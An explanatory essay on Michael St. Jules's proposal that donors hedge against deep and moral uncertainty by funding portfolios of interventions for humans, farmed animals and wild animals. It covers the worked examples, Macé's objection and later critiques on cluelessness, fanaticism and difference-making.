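# Michael St. Jules's proposal to hedge against deep and moral uncertainty

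## What problem was the proposal meant to solve?

Michael St. Jules posted the essay *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 September 2020. The forum is a discussion site for a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with the money and time they give away. St. Jules had in mind donors who cannot tell whether any one intervention (a project that money or work can support, such as distributing bednets) does more good than harm. He proposed that such donors can sometimes divide their budget among a portfolio, or mix, of interventions that together look better than doing nothing on every view the donors find plausible.

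### The case for giving to one cause

The proposal goes against the common advice in effective altruism that a small donor should give everything to the most cost-effective intervention. That advice rests on expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a donor has $1,000 and two options. Intervention A has a 50% chance of doing 10 units of good per $100 and otherwise does none, so its expected value is 5 units per $100. Intervention B reliably does 4 units per $100. Giving everything to A has an expected value of 50 units, an even split has 45, and giving everything to B has 40. If the donor gives a share x to A, the expected total is 40 + 10x, which rises with x and is highest when A gets all the money.

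Splitting does reduce risk, since a donor who backs only A has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Holden Karnofsky, in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), gave the standard reason not to sacrifice anything for that safety. An investor who loses everything goes bankrupt, but nothing comparable happens to a philanthropist whose grant fails. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was setting out the case against his own organisation's policy.

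He also showed that the argument holds even for a donor who strongly doubts that hens matter. By the estimates he used, the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets, could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns to get companies to stop using caged hens spared over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, and a donor who values hens and humans equally should conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If the donor gives that view only a 1% chance, and thinks that otherwise hens count for nothing, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good per dollar in expectation.

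Diminishing returns are a familiar reason to split the money even when every number is certain. Suppose intervention A can use only its first $500 well, and beyond that does 2 units of good per $100. Giving it all $1,000 now yields 35 units, while an even split still yields 45. Diminishing returns matter a lot to a large foundation, but St. Jules set them aside by assuming that each further dollar does as much good as the last, which he expected to be roughly true for small donors. Michael Wiebe, an early commenter, considered this a strength of the argument, because any remaining reason to diversify has to come from uncertainty alone.

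### One distribution and one scale

To write down 40 + 10x, the donor needed a probability that intervention A works. Comparing hens with children also required an exchange rate between them. St. Jules objects that donors often have no justified way to choose either number.

The missing probability is a matter of deep uncertainty, in which no single probability distribution seems justified over all the others. In ordinary risk, such as a game of roulette, the odds are known. Suppose the donor can say only that A's chance of working is between 30% and 70%. A is then worth between 3 and 7 units per $100. At the bottom of that range, the total is 40 − 10x, and all the money should go to B. At the top, it is 40 + 30x, and all the money should go to A. The donor should still give everything to one option in either case, but which one depends on a probability the donor doesn't know.

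The missing exchange rate is a matter of moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which ethical view is right or how much different beings' interests count. The 1% calculation about hens assumed that a unit of good means the same thing on both views of hens, so the donor could average across them. Karnofsky doubted that this always makes sense, since the views may have no common measure.

St. Jules treats deep and moral uncertainty together. He uses "worldview" to mean a combination of empirical and ethical beliefs. A donor may find several worldviews plausible without being able to say how much weight each deserves.

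### Complex cluelessness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves gave the resulting predicament its name. *Cluelessness* (2016) starts from the old worry that most of the consequences of any act lie in the far, unforeseeable future. Helping an old lady across the road delays her and everyone she meets by a few seconds. That changes which children some of those people conceive, and one of the children's descendants might be a murderous dictator. Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless, because for every story in which helping leads to the dictator, there is an exactly parallel one in which not helping does. The two deserve equal credence, so they cancel out in expected value.

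Charity evaluators recommended the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bednets, largely because it averts deaths among children under five. But averting a child's death also affects the size of the population. The child may grow up to have children, while parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. If the net result is more people, that might be good or bad. Governments may also feel less pressure to provide health services when outsiders pay for them. These effects could outweigh the value of the life saved, and the arguments about them are not symmetric. For example, the arguments that the world is overpopulated differ from the arguments that it is underpopulated, so the existence of both does not justify treating the two conclusions as equally likely.

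Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases in which a person has some reasons to think that the unforeseen consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

### Sets of probabilities and the maximality rule

Greaves explored the idea that someone in this position should represent their beliefs with a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and Andreas Mogensen took it further in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019). The set contains one distribution for each way of weighing the evidence that the person has no good reason to discard. Each distribution gives every option an expected value. Because these expected values differ between distributions, the person can't simply maximise expected value and needs another rule.

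Of these rules, Mogensen defends the maximality rule as plausible. It rules out an option only if some alternative has higher expected value under every distribution in the set. In the example above, where A is worth 3 to 7 units per $100 and B is worth 4, neither rules out the other. A third intervention that reliably does 2 units per $100 would be ruled out, since B is better than it whatever A's chances are.

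Mogensen applied the rule to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children in the United States, at about $7,500 a wish. The Against Malaria Foundation saved the life of a child under five for about $4,500, by the 2018 estimate he used. It seems that a donor who wants to do the most good should prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

If indirect effects count, the donor is not required to choose the charity that saves a child's life over Make-A-Wish. Mogensen found studies pointing both ways on how child mortality affects birth rates. More people might mean more strain on the environment, but also more inventions. Any of this could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and on one estimate that he cites, cutting that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. A change in extinction risk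 of one part in ten thousand trillion would then matter at least as much as the life of the child whom the $4,500 saves, and nobody can claim to know whether an effect that small is good or bad. So, Mogensen argues, at least one probability distribution in a reasonable person's set will favour Make-A-Wish, and the maximality rule permits giving to either charity. The donor should not regard the two as equally good either, since there is no verdict on how they compare.

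He admits that he cannot prove anyone's set must be so wide, and he relies on intuition for that step. He also admits that the maximality rule has faults, one of which bears directly on hedging. Suppose you can place a proposition's probability only between 30% and 70%, and you will be offered two bets on it, one after the other. The first pays $15 if the proposition is false and costs you $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if it is true and costs you $10 if it is false. Each bet has an expected value somewhere between −$2.50 and $7.50, so the rule lets you refuse each one when it is offered, even though accepting both would guarantee you a gain of $5.

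The trouble comes from judging the bets one at a time. If they are treated as a single choice among packages, refusing both is worse than accepting both under every distribution, so the same rule eliminates refusing both. St. Jules recommends roughly this approach to donors. He accepts the maximality rule as a test that consequentialists (people who judge acts by their results) are rationally required to apply, and he wants them to apply it to whole portfolios.

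### Is there always a best guess?

The problem doesn't arise if rational people always have a single probability for everything. That is the orthodox Bayesian position, and Greaves herself granted that it might be correct. On this view, the donor thinks hard about population, politics and extinction, settles on some probabilities, however rough, and maximises expected value. If a small donor does this and also has a single ethical scale, expected value is again linear in the amount given, and the donor has no reason to hedge.

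St. Jules argued the point with the forum author MichaelA in May 2021, in the comments on MichaelA's *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)* (2021). St. Jules had listed ways in which work meant to improve the far future could backfire, and MichaelA replied on 7 May that people should "basically just factor that into their expected value". MichaelA thought basically every decision meets the criteria for complex cluelessness. He wanted to drop the term and talk about matters of degree, such as how far new evidence would move a probability. Gregory Lewis's *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) also recast the problem as one of fragile credences. St. Jules answered MichaelA, also on 7 May, that two people with the same information and the same ethics could still disagree about whether an intervention is good or bad, "depending basically on whims", meaning their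 priors and the weights they happened to choose. He often had no best guess of his own, because any number he might pick seemed so arbitrary.

MichaelA is right that the structure is very common. Greaves had already pointed this out, with examples ranging from going to war to giving up caffeine. But nobody can work out the missing number from the fact that the structure is common.

The fullest defence of doing without a single probability is Anthony DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025). His main example is a campaign to pause AI development, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe by giving safety research time to catch up, or might increase it by handing the lead to less careful developers. Suppose you put the probability that a pause would help somewhere between 45% and 65%. To test whether this is just another way of reporting 55%, DiGiovanni imagines you learn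 that an open letter in favour of a pause, which had nearly 34,000 signatures, has reached 40,000. Someone who was at exactly 50% should now lean towards the pause, but someone who had no idea how to weigh the arguments should still have no idea, because the new evidence is tiny compared with what is unresolved. That second reaction seems reasonable, and if it is, being clueless is different from holding a shaky best guess.

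St. Jules concedes that the ends of the range are somewhat arbitrary, but thinks a range is less arbitrary than a single number. Taking the midpoint does not help, since different ways of breaking the question down give different midpoints. You could name a number if someone forced you to, but that would not make it your belief.

Lewis had objected, more practically, that forecasters who commit to precise probabilities on hard geopolitical questions do better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that this is no evidence of similar skill about the far future, where nobody has a track record and small differences in probability can change the conclusion. As for everyday life, he points out that no plausible probability distribution makes it safer to wander blindly into the road than to stay on the pavement. But the distributions do disagree when the goal is to improve the whole future for everyone.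 His answer to MichaelA seems fair, though it leaves a problem for anyone who does have that goal.

DiGiovanni defends imprecise beliefs in general, but leaves for later work the question of how imprecise beliefs about the far future should be. A donor can therefore reasonably accept the premise that St. Jules needs, but nobody has shown that donors have to accept it.

### What Open Philanthropy had already done

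Others in effective altruism had argued for spreading money across causes before St. Jules. Open Philanthropy was already practising what Karnofsky called worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. One of Karnofsky's arguments was that, at the scale of his budget, ten times the money might achieve only about twice as much in a given cause. For example, there might be ten worldviews, one of which points to giving that is five times as good as the rest. If an equal share of the budget does one unit of good in each of the nine lesser causes and five in the best one, spreading the money achieves 14 units. Putting all of it into the best cause achieves 10.

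That calculation depends on diminishing returns, so it is of little use to someone giving away $1,000. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, makes the same point in its current, undated page on *Worldview Diversification*. It puts more weight there on the lack of a shared scale for comparing worldviews, and adds that smaller donors can sensibly focus on a single area.

St. Jules built on Karnofsky's discussion of strong uncertainty but made the indirect effects of grants central. Karnofsky had mentioned them only in passing, as one more reason why a worldview might turn out better or worse than it looks. Saving human lives, for example, may increase the number of animals on factory farms, because the people saved will eat meat. A funder who gives one grant to bednets and another to hen welfare, and judges each only by its own cause, never checks whether the hen welfare grant is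 large enough to offset the harm the bednets may do to animals. St. Jules thought that most organisations neglected such effects. In his own example, he combines three interventions, for humans, farmed animals and wild animals, counts each one's possible harm to the other two groups, and sets their shares to make up for it.

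## How can a mix beat doing nothing when no single intervention surely does?

The example has a global health programme (H), a campaign for farmed animals (F) and a project for wild animals (W). St. Jules tracks three components for each intervention, one for each group it might affect, and gives each component a range of expected values. The range covers the expected values under every probability distribution that the donor finds plausible. He chose the numbers to illustrate the method, not as estimates.

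| Intervention | Humans | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| F | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| W | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |

The figures show how much good each unit of money does compared with doing nothing. A unit of good for humans may not equal a unit for farmed animals, so the donor can't add up a row. H is sure to help humans in expectation, but it may harm farmed animals if the people it helps eat more meat. F and W have side effects that could be good or bad. Every row therefore contains a negative number, and the donor can't say that any of the three does more good than harm.

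Now suppose the donor has 10 units of money and gives 1 to H, 4 to F and 5 to W. The worst case for each group, meaning the lowest expected value in the plausible range, is the sum of the lowest figures:

- Humans: 100 − (4 × 10) − (5 × 10) = 10
- Farmed animals: −300 + (4 × 100) − (5 × 10) = 50
- Wild animals: −50 − (4 × 100) + (5 × 100) = 50

The highest figures add up in the same way:

- Humans: 200 + (4 × 10) + (5 × 10) = 290
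- Farmed animals: 50 + (4 × 1,000) + (5 × 10) = 4,100
- Wild animals: 50 + (4 × 100) + (5 × 1,000) = 5,450

The portfolio is therefore worth 10 to 290 for humans, 50 to 4,100 for farmed animals and 50 to 5,450 for wild animals. All these values are positive, so the portfolio is better in expectation than doing nothing, however the donor weighs the three groups against each other. These are expected values, so it could still turn out badly.

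Adding up the lowest figures assumes that all the worst cases could hold at once. If some of them can't hold together, this portfolio still passes, and others may too.

No split of the money between only two of the interventions is enough. If the donor leaves out W, both H and F may harm wild animals, with nothing to make up for it. In the same way, leaving out F may leave farmed animals worse off, and leaving out H may leave humans worse off. In other cases, two interventions can be enough. A campaign that raises the price of fish may lead people to eat more chicken, and one that raises the price of chicken may lead them to eat more fish, but St. Jules points out that the two campaigns together can reduce consumption of both.

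### How much the numbers can change

St. Jules did not calculate how far the example depends on his exact figures, so the limits that follow are not his. Let h, f and w be the shares of the budget that go to H, F and W. The three worst cases are all positive if:

- Humans: 100h − 10f − 10w > 0
- Farmed animals: −300h + 100f − 10w > 0
- Wild animals: −50h − 100f + 100w > 0

The shares add up to 1, so the condition for humans becomes 110h > 10, and H must get more than about 9.1% of the budget. The condition for farmed animals becomes f > (10 + 290h)/110, and the condition for wild animals becomes f < (100 − 150h)/200. Both can hold only if h is below about 12.1%. If H gets 10%, as in the example, F must get between 35.5% and 42.5%, and W gets the rest.

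That is a narrow band, and modest changes to the table eliminate it. If H's worst case for farmed animals falls from −300 to below about −422.5, no mix works. The same happens if H's worst case for humans falls from 100 to below about 73, F's for farmed animals from 100 to below about 74, or W's for wild animals from 100 to below 65. So the result holds if any one of these three benefits is a quarter smaller, but not if it is half as large. Estimates for wild animals could easily be off by more than half, since people disagree even about whether an intervention helps or harms them.

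A commenter called Pagw tried the method on real charities in October 2020, using pessimistic assumptions about meat eating. If saving a life adds 60 years of human life, and each person's diet keeps 10 farmed animals alive at any time, then each life saved adds 600 animal-years of farming. Pagw used an estimate from the research group Founders Pledge that a dollar given to The Humane League's corporate campaigns bought 10 hen-years in aviaries instead of battery cages. Pagw guessed that this change was a tenth as good as removing the hens from farming, so a dollar would offset one animal-year and $600 would offset one life saved. That was about 20% of what the Malaria Consortium needed to save a life, which suggested splitting donations 5 to 1 between the Malaria Consortium and The Humane League.

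St. Jules liked the approach but doubted that cage-free campaigns were a reliable offset. More hens die on the farm in cage-free systems, so he worried that the campaigns might do more harm than good, at least in the short term. He had more confidence in work on humane slaughter. If he was right to worry, F's range for farmed animals would start below zero, and giving F more money would make the worst case worse. A donor who wants to hedge needs, for each group, at least one intervention that reliably benefits it.

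### What St. Jules recommends

St. Jules first recommends that donors avoid dominated portfolios. A portfolio is dominated if another is better on at least one plausible worldview and worse on none. This advice is close to the maximality rule, which he considers rationally required.

In the example, it rules out doing nothing or keeping any money back, since the donor could always spend the remainder on the 1:4:5 mix. But it doesn't determine how the donor should divide the budget. Each intervention is the best of the three for its own group, so any change in the division leaves at least one group worse off on some plausible view. Giving everything to any one of H, F or W is still permissible.

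Only St. Jules's further recommendation, to choose a robustly positive portfolio if there is one, rules out giving everything to a single cause. It also rules out splitting everything between two, and keeps H's share between 9.1% and 12.1%. He endorses this recommendation more weakly, as "more a personal preference" than a requirement, though he thinks people in effective altruism often assume something like it. He expected it to move some money from global health and extinction risk to nonhuman animals and s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale).

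His other advice, on side effects, whole portfolios and arbitrary probabilities, restates the reasoning behind the proposal. In a later edit, he added that donors don't need to hedge everything at once and can sometimes deal with a side effect later or assume that someone else will.

So a donor who gives everything to bednets may be acting rationally, even by St. Jules's own standards. The case against that donor depends on whether it makes sense to insist that donations be better than doing nothing.

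### Doing nothing as the benchmark

The preference for robustly positive portfolios depends on the donor's benchmark, while the advice to avoid dominated portfolios does not, because it only compares portfolios with each other. The 1:4:5 mix in the example stands out only because the donor compares it with doing nothing. If the benchmark were an even three-way split, no other way of spending the full budget would be better for all three groups on every plausible view, because any change would leave some group worse off on at least one view. The same is true of any other benchmark that spends the full budget.

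St. Jules admitted that this "seems non-consequentialist". It treats one option differently from the rest, whereas consequentialists usually see no fundamental difference between acting and failing to act. He also noticed that his preference resembled risk aversion about the difference one makes, which James Snowden had called incompatible with impartiality. In *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019), Snowden argues that choices affecting only yourself differ from choices affecting others, and that when other people's welfare is at stake, you should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare.

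St. Jules has a partial answer. His donor is averse to not knowing the odds, rather than to risk, and has no single expected welfare to maximise. But Snowden's appeal to impartiality still has force, because suffering is no better for farmed animals when the donor's money didn't cause it.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) develop this objection in *On the desire to make a difference*. They accept for the sake of argument that "doing nothing" is well defined, and ask whether a benevolent person would care about ambiguity (unknown odds) in the difference they make. In one example, a woman can't put a probability on which of two parties will win an election. Whichever wins, she can improve the nation's welfare in proportion to how close she is to that party. She should befriend both parties if she wants to be sure of her own influence, but only the one she expects to govern worse if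 she is worried about how the country will fare.

They also show that several people who think this way can do worse together. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball from each urn. Two donors each choose an urn to bet on. One donor wins if the ball from her urn is black, and the other wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn saves slightly more, say 11. Donors who are averse enough to ambiguity in their own contributions will both choose the known urn. Exactly one of them wins, so they save 10 lives. If they had both chosen the unknown urn, exactly one of them would still have won, so they would have been certain to save 11.

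St. Jules's preference allows either choice here, since even the worst bet saves lives in expectation. But it has the same problem if the bets can backfire. Suppose that a win on the unknown urn saves 30 lives and a loss causes 22 deaths, and that each donor could instead save one life for certain. If the chance of drawing black is between 40% and 60%, each bet is worth between −1.2 and 9.2 lives in expectation. Only the certain life is robustly positive, so both donors choose it and save two lives in total. One bet on each colour would have saved eight for certain. A donor who could bet on both colours would hedge, but these donors can each bet on only one.

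The two donors could avoid the loss by judging their combined portfolio. St. Jules considered having the effective altruism community judge its portfolio this way, but doubted there was any fundamental reason to decide as that particular group. He thought moral reasons either depend on the individual agent or apply to everyone. Greaves and colleagues similarly ask why the relevant group should be just these two donors and not all agents. They suspect this reasoning leads back to caring directly about how good the world is.

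They conclude only that these forms of caution are not pure benevolence, which is a problem for donors who thought they were being benevolent. They do not say that caring about the difference you make yourself is always wrong, since it might come from, for example, a wish for a meaningful life.

St. Jules later came to a similar view. *Better difference-making views* (2024) objects that the standard kind of risk aversion about the difference one makes privileges a default option. Almost any intervention can backfire, so this caution may also lead people to do nothing. He compares it, "perhaps uncharitably", to wanting to keep his hands clean, and says that some of his arguments also apply to ambiguity aversion. One alternative he suggests is to use a randomly chosen option as the benchmark. In a 2026 comment, he noted that if a donor assigns each small unit of money at random, the result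 approaches an even split. An even split in his 2020 example has a worst case of −70 for farmed animals per unit of money, so this benchmark would have failed the test he used then.

A consequentialist has no obvious reason to prefer robustly positive portfolios. The preference makes more sense for someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but that person may not think that helping one group makes up for harming another.

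### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Fanaticism means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any more certain good. St. Jules's 2020 post does not discuss it, so what his proposal implies about it has to be inferred. Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), illustrates the problem with a donor who has $2,000. The donor can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is 1 in 10^100. For any probability above zero, a large enough finite payoff gives the same result.

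Wilkinson finds fanaticism counterintuitive but accepts it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. For example, he argues that people who reject fanaticism must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let tiny differences in probability matter to an absurd degree.

Hedging does not prevent fanaticism within a single component. Suppose that, per unit of money, a research project has between a 1 and 10 in a trillion chance of doing 2,000 trillion units of good for wild animals. Its expected value for them is between 2,000 and 20,000 units. If its side effects are the same as W's, it dominates W, and following St. Jules's advice means dropping W in favour of research that will almost certainly achieve nothing. The donor can keep W only if some plausible distribution gives the research a much smaller chance of success, or a chance of doing harm.

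The preference for robustly positive portfolios does offer some protection between components. When donors average across moral views, a view with large enough stakes can decide the outcome, as in Karnofsky's calculation, where a 1% chance that hens matter was enough to favour hen welfare. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* goes further, arguing that the option only a fanatic would choose wins even if the donor gives the views unequal credence. In St. Jules's example, by contrast, raising the top of W's range from 1,000 to a billion would not change which portfolios are robustly positive, because that depends only on the worst cases. H would still need more than 9.1% of the budget.

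The drawback of this protection is that any worldview the donor admits, however improbable, can rule out every mix. Suppose that on one of them, each unit given to H has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing 500 billion units of harm to farmed animals. H's worst case for farmed animals is now −500, which is past the limit of −422.5, so no mix works. A tiny chance of vast harm then determines the donor's choice, just as a tiny chance of vast benefit determines the fanatic's. A worldview with absolute moral rules can also rule out every mix, because no amount of good elsewhere makes up for breaking a rule.

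The donor could refuse to consider such worldviews. In an October 2020 comment, St. Jules asks only for positive expected value on worldviews the donor finds "plausible enough to consider". But then a small difference in plausibility near the threshold can determine whether a worldview blocks a portfolio or is ignored, which is close to the sensitivity Wilkinson complains about. It would help if donors could give more weight to the worldviews they find more likely without assigning them exact probabilities. St. Jules asked in the post whether that could justify stronger rules, but did not propose any.

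## Does hedging survive if effects can be added up, or cannot be foreseen?

The 1:4:5 mix helps humans, farmed animals and wild animals separately, so the donor never has to say how much good for one group is worth relative to good for another. Nicolas Macé, commenting on St. Jules's post in June 2025, showed that if the donor can make that comparison, at least one intervention in the mix is no worse than doing nothing, even in its own worst case. This makes it hard to see why anyone should hedge.

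### Macé's proof

Let wᵢ be the money that a portfolio gives to intervention i, and let aᵢⱼ be the worst case of that intervention for component j, per unit of money. If the portfolio is no worse than doing nothing for any component, then:

Σᵢ wᵢaᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every component j

If a unit of good is worth the same in every component, the donor can add these sums together:

Σᵢ wᵢ(Σⱼaᵢⱼ) ≥ 0

The part in brackets is intervention i's worst-case total. If every intervention in the portfolio had a negative total, the whole sum would be negative. So at least one of them has a total of zero or more, and the donor could fund that one alone. The proof also works if some components count for more than others, as long as the weights are fixed.

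In St. Jules's example, equal weights give these worst-case totals per unit of money:

- H: 100 − 300 − 50 = −250
- F: −10 + 100 − 100 = −10
- W: −10 − 10 + 100 = 80

W alone is therefore better in expectation than doing nothing. So is the mix, but its worst-case total is only 11 per unit of money, because it is an average of the three totals, weighted by budget share. No mix can do better in the worst case than W alone.

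Macé asked St. Jules how the donor becomes confident that W does more good than harm and why, given that confidence, the donor should not put everything into W.

### When the weights are uncertain

St. Jules accepted the proof. His main answer to the second question was that he might be uncertain about moral weights between species, and then he would have no fixed weights to add with. Neither of them worked out what this does to the example, but it is easy to check. Say the donor finds three sets of weights plausible. One counts all groups equally, another counts each unit of good for humans ten times, and another does the same for farmed animals. The worst-case totals per unit of money are:

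| Weights (humans, farmed, wild) | H | F | W | 1:4:5 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −250 | −10 | 80 | 11 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 650 | −100 | −10 | 20 |
| 1, 10, 1 | −2,950 | 890 | −10 | 56 |

Macé's proof holds in every row, but the intervention it identifies is W in the first, H in the second and F in the third. No single intervention passes under all three sets of weights, but the mix does. Because the mix is positive for each group, it would also pass under any other weights, unless some were negative or all were zero.

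This matters only if the donor is fairly uncertain about the weights. W's worst-case total is positive whenever ten times the weight of wild animals is more than the weights of humans and farmed animals combined, and a donor who is sure of that can fund W alone. The factor of ten is only a product of the invented figures, but uncertainty about animals' weights can be very wide. Karnofsky's donor, for example, thought that hens might matter as much as humans or not at all.

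If the donor averages the three sets of weights, the result depends on which unit is held fixed. If a unit for wild animals always counts as 1, the average weights are 4, 4 and 1. F then has the best worst-case total, at 260, and H has the worst, at −850. If a unit for farmed animals always counts as 1 instead, the same three views average to 3.7, 1 and 0.7. H is then best, at 35, and F fails, at −7. This dependence on the choice of unit is a version of what philosophers call the two envelopes problem, which St. Jules gave as another reason why a donor may be unable to add the components up.

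He had already found a problem with units in his own method. In November 2021, he conceded that it "doesn't really handle moral uncertainty well, since it effectively assumes a particular normalization", meaning a choice of how large a unit of good on one moral view is compared with a unit on another. For example, on one view H might do 300 units of harm to farmed animals and F 1,000 units of good, while on a second view the figures are 30 and 100. An even split between H and F is good for farmed animals on both views, but the method rejects it because it takes the lowest figure for each intervention, which is −300 for H and 100 for F. If the second view's units were a tenth of the size, its figures would match the first view's and the split would pass.

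St. Jules thought the general idea could still be useful if donors offset the harm a portfolio does according to some moral views and look for a portfolio that is positive according to every view. Checking each view separately, as in the table of weights, avoids the difficulty, because changing the units cannot turn a gain into a loss within a single view.

In April 2026, Vasco Grilo asked St. Jules whether someone could add up the effects if they had precise probabilities, believed in objective moral facts, and thought that only total pleasure minus pain mattered. St. Jules thought not, "due to gradations and multiple reference points". He did not elaborate, but the difficulty is presumably something like this. Suppose humans can feel 100 distinguishable levels of pain and hens can feel ten. If the worst pain is equally bad for both, each step on the hen's scale is worth ten human steps.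 If the smallest noticeable step is equally bad for both, the hen's worst pain is only a tenth as bad as the human's. Someone adding up the effects needs a reason to choose one of these assumptions, and it isn't obvious what that reason would be.

### When the effects are linked

St. Jules also suggested that a donor might prefer a mix because they are averse to making no difference. Helping insects, for example, might have positive expected value but be very likely to achieve nothing. This defence is weak because he later criticised that kind of caution himself, and he granted that a risk-neutral donor would probably fund the single intervention.

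His last reply is more interesting because it works even if the donor has fixed weights. Macé's proof assumes that every worst case could happen at once. Suppose that A and B are each worth between −1 and 2, but B is always worth exactly 1 minus A's value. Either alone might do harm, but together they are always worth 1. St. Jules admitted that such exact cancellation is unrealistic, and only wondered whether real interventions could be combined so that the range of their total value is entirely positive.

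One pairing in St. Jules's original post shows how uncertain effects might cancel out. A donor who funds life-saving programmes may not know whether a larger population is good or bad, and family planning has the opposite effect on population. Suppose one extra person's effects on the rest of the world have an unknown value v, somewhere between −5 and 5. If saving a life is worth 2 + v and averting a birth is worth 1 − v, either could be harmful on its own, but one of each is worth 3 whatever v is.

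The match doesn't have to be perfect. If the family planning cancels only 80% of the extra population, the pair is worth 3 + 0.2v, which is between 2 and 4. But if v could be anywhere between −500 and 500, a mismatch of even 1% could make the pair harmful. The less the donor knows about the value of population, the more exactly they need to know how each programme affects population size. St. Jules called this "a careful balancing act" and warned that it might not work out.

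### Where the assured benefits come from

Macé's first question is harder to answer. The example assumes that the donor knows W is worth at least 100 to wild animals. St. Jules agreed that, in his illustration, hedging cannot help a donor who has no intervention that is better overall than doing nothing.

Pagw's estimate that $600 would offset the harm to farmed animals from each life saved shows how hard it is to know the size of such effects. The figures date from 2020 and are only illustrative. Pagw assumed that each life saved adds one person to the population. A review had suggested 0.5 to 0.67 people, because parents have fewer children when fewer of their children die, but Pagw rounded up to be pessimistic.

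St. Jules worried that cage-free campaigns might harm hens. He also pointed out that the sum left out descendants, changes in how much meat people eat and how many children they have, and the possible arrival of cheap alternatives to meat. He thought descendants and changing diets could dominate the effect on animals.

The cost of the offset is sensitive to the inputs. If moving a hen to an aviary is a hundredth as good as sparing her the farm altogether, rather than a tenth, the offset costs $6,000, about twice what it cost to save the life. Counting two more generations of the same size triples the cost of the offset.

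St. Jules thought that family planning might be the most promising offset. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps to found new charities and where he was then an intern, estimated that one of its charities could avert an unintended birth for $144. If each life saved adds one person, as Pagw assumed, the offset would cost $144 per life saved, and this figure would not depend on how aviaries affect hens. But the charity had no track record. And on some views of population ethics, creating happy people is good, so averting births is a loss for humans.

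Pagw then argued more generally that an intervention's possible effects may have no limit, so a donor always has to accept some chance of harm. Pagw asked whether there should be a maximum permitted chance, or whether it is enough for the expected effect to be positive in each area. St. Jules chose the second option, so a known risk of harm need not disqualify an intervention.

For instance, a campaign might do 10 units of good if it succeeds and 20 units of harm if it backfires. If the chance of backfiring is known to be 30%, the campaign is worth 1 unit in expectation and passes. If the donor can only say that the chance is between 10% and 50%, the campaign is worth between −5 and 7 units in expectation and needs a hedge. If the range were 10% to 30%, it would pass without one. The donor doesn't need a guarantee against harm, but does need some limit on how likely it is.

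### Adding the far future

The commenter guneyulasturker argued in February 2025 that nobody has such limits for the long run. The example needs at least one reliable intervention for each group, and guneyulasturker could not think of any that was definitely positive in the long term. On this argument, the table should have question marks instead of numbers.

St. Jules replied that he only needed interventions that were positive in expectation for some group a donor could identify in advance. The donor could leave out far-future beings, or include them and add interventions that were positive in expectation for some of them. Guneyulasturker asked whether any such interventions existed, and the exchange ended there.

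Even if such an intervention exists, the original example has little room for it. We can add far-future beings as a fourth group, and a fourth intervention, L, which is worth at least 100 to them per unit of money and at worst −10 to each of the other groups. Protecting the first three groups takes so much spending on H, F and W that L can get at most about 18% of the budget. If H, F and W could each do more than about 22.5 units of harm to far-future beings per unit of money, no mix protects all four groups. That threshold is less than a quarter of L's assured benefit, and people who worry about the far future usually expect indirect effects on it to be enormous.

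DiGiovanni would not grant the donor L either. In *Cluelessness*, a June 2026 post that shares its short title with Greaves's paper, DiGiovanni argues from what he calls unawareness. People can picture many possible futures only in vague outline, such as "misaligned AIs take over", which covers futures of very different value. Other futures have not occurred to anyone at all. The argument has three premises:

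1. To prefer one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, you must have reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could weigh up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no reason to expect that this idealised self would rank either action higher, or rank them equally.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

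If DiGiovanni is right, nobody has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action to any other. He thinks honesty and compassion can still guide people, so he does not conclude that nothing matters. But choosing a portfolio is an action, as is doing nothing, so his argument implies that no portfolio is robustly positive once all its consequences count. Linked effects would help only if the donor knew that the unforeseen consequences of one intervention mirrored those of another.

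DiGiovanni disputes the natural reply that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out. He argues that discovering a new consideration should also change what you expect of those still undiscovered, and that these changes need not balance exactly. The third premise is the most open to doubt. DiGiovanni supports it partly with effective altruists' record of finding considerations that reverse their view of an intervention, but he acknowledges that people have different intuitions about how far to extrapolate from it.

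### Do the critics of unawareness help?

Critics answered him during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), from 17 to 23 August. The week's essay competition drew 76 entries, and Aldred and Tremlett (2026) announced the winners in *Results*.

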